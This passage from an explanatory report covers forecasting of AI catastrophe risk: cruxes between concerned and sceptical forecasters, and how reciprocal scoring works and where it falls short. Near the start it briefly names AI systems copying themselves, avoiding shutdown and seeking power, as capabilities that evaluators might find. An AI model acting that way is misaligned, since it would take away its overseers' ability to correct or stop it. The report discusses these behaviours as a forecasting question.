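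During the project, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' stayed near 0.1%. The arguments were not the main cause of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the greater attention that policymakers and the public paid to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

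The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants.

At least half of each group found a question that was 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. As an example of an effect this size, the institute describes a concerned person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance. If the event happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, it rises to 29.7%. The two groups' most informative questions were mostly different. The concerned participants' questions were about research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies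 and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes. Nearly all the resolved AI questions concern benchmark scores and revenues, so a good record on them would do little to show either group that the other is right about catastrophe. It might do more to settle when AGI will arrive, though the project did not test this directly. The groups did disagree about later developments, with median years of 2045 and 2450 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future.

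The result depends on participants' predictions of how they would change their minds, and they may change them more or less than they expect. The institute also did not measure how the cruxes are correlated, so it can't say how several answers together would affect participants' views. Most of the questions resolve in 2030. The institute leaves open how much to trust forecasts about 2100 from the group with the better record by 2030.

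### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions, lets organisers score forecasts before the outcomes are known. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. They can score these predictions within days, even if the question concerns 2100.

The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to try to get the answer right. If they all do, the best prediction of the other team's forecast is one's own best estimate of the truth. But forecasters can also agree on a lazy answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. If the prize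 is for matching, nobody gains by being the only one to switch from any of these shared answers. Once everyone knows that at least one person will do the serious work, only the third answer remains stable, provided that the others also expect serious work to lead everyone to the same answer.

To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 people ten questions about outcomes less than a month ahead, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person a prize based on accuracy by Brier score, a prize for predicting the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, or a prize drawn by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group. Rewarding people for predicting the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, although the Brier group did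 slightly better on a second measure, which used full distributions.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the method depends on. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that participants were predicting a separate panel of proven forecasters, which is closer to the related technique of proxy scoring than to two teams predicting each other. The questions were also short-range, and superforecasters are known to do well on such questions.

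In the researchers' second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of total COVID-19 deaths were much too low. The participants' median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when about 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when 317,000 had died by late September. The agreement between the teams did not indicate that both might be too optimistic.

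A forecaster rewarded for matching another team also has a reason to hide disagreement with it. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, expects the other team to say 10%, and cares equally about being right and matching that team. With squared penalties for missing either target, the best answer is 20%. If matching matters three times as much as being right, the best answer is 15%. Of 19 participants who answered a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, with an average difference of 15%. The researchers' remedy is to choose forecasters whose records make systematic error unlikely. This may not work for AI, as the superforecasters' 2022 benchmark forecasts showed.

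Weighting forecasters by how well they predict other people's views can change a pooled estimate a lot. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that in the 2022 tournament, the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' views put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments better, and so had better reasons for their low estimates.

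That may be right, but the same pattern could appear even if no one understands the risk better than anyone else. Suppose most people put the risk near 1% and everyone assumes others think as they do. People who believe 1% will then predict the group's answers better than people who believe 20%. Weighting by these scores would move the pooled estimate towards the majority view, whether or not that view is right.

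Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used a similar idea to set weights directly in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*. They estimated forecasters' expertise from how their forecasts related to other people's, without using past results. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the weighted forecasts were more accurate than those of a variety of existing methods. Such weights could help combine the forecasts of a survey panel, but they would penalize a method that was the only one to be right.

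Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 proposal that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They call scores based on such agreement a silver standard, to be trusted only where they help to predict outcomes. Their test, shadowing, pairs each question about an event with one about other people's forecasts of it. Organisers could then check whether one year's predictions of the other team's forecasts help to predict outcomes in each of the next two years. The researchers expect accuracy to fall as forecasts look further ahead, but more slowly for predictions of other people's forecasts than for predictions of events. They had no data on how fast either would fall when they made the proposal.
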